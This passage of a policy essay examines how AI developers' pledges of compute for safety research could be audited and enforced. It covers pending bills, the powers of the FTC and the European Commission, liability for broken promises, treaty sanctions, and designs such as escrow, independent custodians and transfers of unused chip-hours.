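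Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act might come closer because it would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. An auditor might need to know how much compute a developer gives to that work, and so how much it gives to everything else. But auditing how compute is used does not set a minimum or maximum share for that use. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which may help the bill, although Trump could still veto it.

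Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 also address AI auditing. The 2025 text of the California bill would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. That could make auditors more trustworthy, but enrolment alone doesn't give them a right to see a developer's compute records. When a law requires auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, they have a reason to examine its compute only if the plan includes a commitment on compute.

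### Who can demand the records?

The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over information for a study, as it did when its staff examined the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It could probably use this power, without a new law, to make developers report how they divide their compute. Such a study would describe one period, often long after it ended, and would not require developers to change how they divide their compute.

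The European Commission can demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, including details of how much compute they used in training. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover the compute used for a particular model, but they don't require a developer to show what share of its chips it used for safety work.

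The think tank IFP recommends that the US government build up the expertise it would need for regular inspections. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 19 hours in the third quarter of 2026. IFP also wants the centre to work with industry on verification technology, including a data centre whose computations outsiders could fully verify, which nobody has built yet.

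Companies may fear that a government would use inspections to punish firms it dislikes. The AI Futures Project thinks compute rules are less open to this abuse than limits on risk, because they apply equally to every leading developer. An official who wants to harm one company can exaggerate how dangerous its models are, but would find it harder to dispute a count of chip-hours. The official would have more discretion in deciding which of those hours were for "safety".

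### What a breach costs

A supplier has the simplest claim, because a take-or-pay contract lets it bill the developer for any shortfall. But once paid, the supplier has no reason to care whether the developer used the chips for training or testing, or left them idle. Safety researchers who expected to use those chips generally can't sue under the contract, because they are not parties to it.

Suing over a public pledge is much harder. Under US law, a company may be liable if it misleads investors about something important. A broken promise usually counts only if the company never meant to keep it, or later claimed falsely that it was keeping it. A company that sincerely promises 20% and changes its mind a year later has probably not legally misled anyone. Investors would also have to show that they lost money, which could be difficult if moving chips from safety research to products had raised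 profits.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and a settlement that took effect in 2012 turned those voluntary promises into an enforceable order, with independent assessments of the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating that order. The assessments had not prevented the violations, and one assessor had found Facebook's controls effective for a period in which the commission later found serious failures. For a compute pledge, the commission would also have to show that the false claim was likely to affect what customers buy.

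A developer could make its pledge easier to enforce by writing it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. If a large developer fails to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This penalty is small for a company like Anthropic, which spent $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A similar requirement would at least have given OpenAI's researchers a public explanation of why the company dropped the 20% share.

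A fine deters cheating only if it accounts for the chance that the cheating goes undetected. Suppose a developer gains $3 million by moving a million chip-hours from safety research to a product, and an audit has a 30% chance of detecting the move. The fine has to exceed $10 million, because a smaller one would cost the developer less than $3 million on average.

Countries that sign a treaty have no attorney general to enforce it, so they need to agree in advance on what follows a breach. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did this unusually well. If one of the parties formally complained that Iran was breaking the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's allies therefore couldn't veto the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, although Russia and China disputed their right to do so.

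A treaty on compute could use the same design, with responses that match the size of the breach. A million unexplained chip-hours might lead to an extra inspection within days. If a country refused the inspection, other members could stop deliveries of new chips to it. Thirty days would be too long to wait in the most serious cases, such as a secret training run that could finish in a week.

### Stronger ways to bind a developer

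Several designs would put some of the money or compute beyond the developer's control. All have precedents elsewhere, but no AI developer has publicly used escrow or an independent custodian to guarantee its own safety compute:

| Design | What happens if the developer falls short | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Money in escrow | A third party pays the deposit to outside researchers | Common in business sales, but not for a safety-compute pledge |
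| Compute held by an independent party | The developer can't take the compute back | For general research, but not for a developer's own safety share |
| Expiry of unused allocations | The safety team loses the hours | Yes, at public supercomputing centres |
| Transfer to outside researchers | Outsiders receive the unused hours | Only small donations of compute, without an automatic transfer |

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds money until somebody meets a condition. Suppose a developer promises its safety team 4 million chip-hours in a quarter and deposits $8 million, or $2 for each hour. If an auditor confirms that the team received all the hours, the developer gets its money back. If the team received only 3 million, the neutral party gives $2 million to outside researchers, who can rent the missing million hours elsewhere.

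The deposit has to exceed what the developer could gain by diverting the chips. If chips become scarce and an hour is worth $3 to the developer, it can divert a million hours, gain $3 million and lose only its $2 million deposit. The agreement should set the deposit well above the expected price of the chips. That could be expensive for a large pledge, since 20% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would be $10 billion. Depositing one quarter's share at a time would reduce the sum to about $2.5 billion.

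Anthropic will own the Public Benefit Fund it announced in October, and no outsider can claim the shares if the company spends too little, so the fund is not an escrow.

An independent custodian would hold the compute itself. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024 that gives researchers access to computing from government agencies and private companies. A similar body could allocate the compute a developer has committed to safety research, so the developer's managers couldn't take it back when they revise the budget. This would suit research on openly available models. For research on an unreleased model, the developer would have to copy the model to someone else's data centre, where it might be easier to steal. The custodian could instead control an account inside the developer's own data centre, but the developer could still physically switch the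 chips off.

Letting unused hours expire works badly when a developer has promised a minimum amount of compute. If a safety team loses the hours it doesn't use, the developer can benefit by delaying the team's projects until the end of the quarter and then taking the chips for something else. Expiry is more useful under a cap, where it stops a developer from saving up allowance. Public supercomputing centres sometimes take back hours from projects that fall behind, which is sensible because other researchers get them.

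A safety pledge could follow the same principle by requiring the developer to give unused chip-hours to outside researchers. If the safety team used only 3 million of its 4 million chip-hours, outsiders would get the other million in the next quarter. The developer would then gain no compute by obstructing its own team.

Developers already give small amounts of compute to outsiders. They let METR use their models for free, and OpenAI will provide Apollo Research with the compute it needs for its tests. Much larger transfers might be hard to use at short notice, since a university group can't plan good experiments for a million chip-hours in a few days. The developer could announce the amount a quarter ahead, or pay researchers the market price of the compute so they can rent chips when they are ready.
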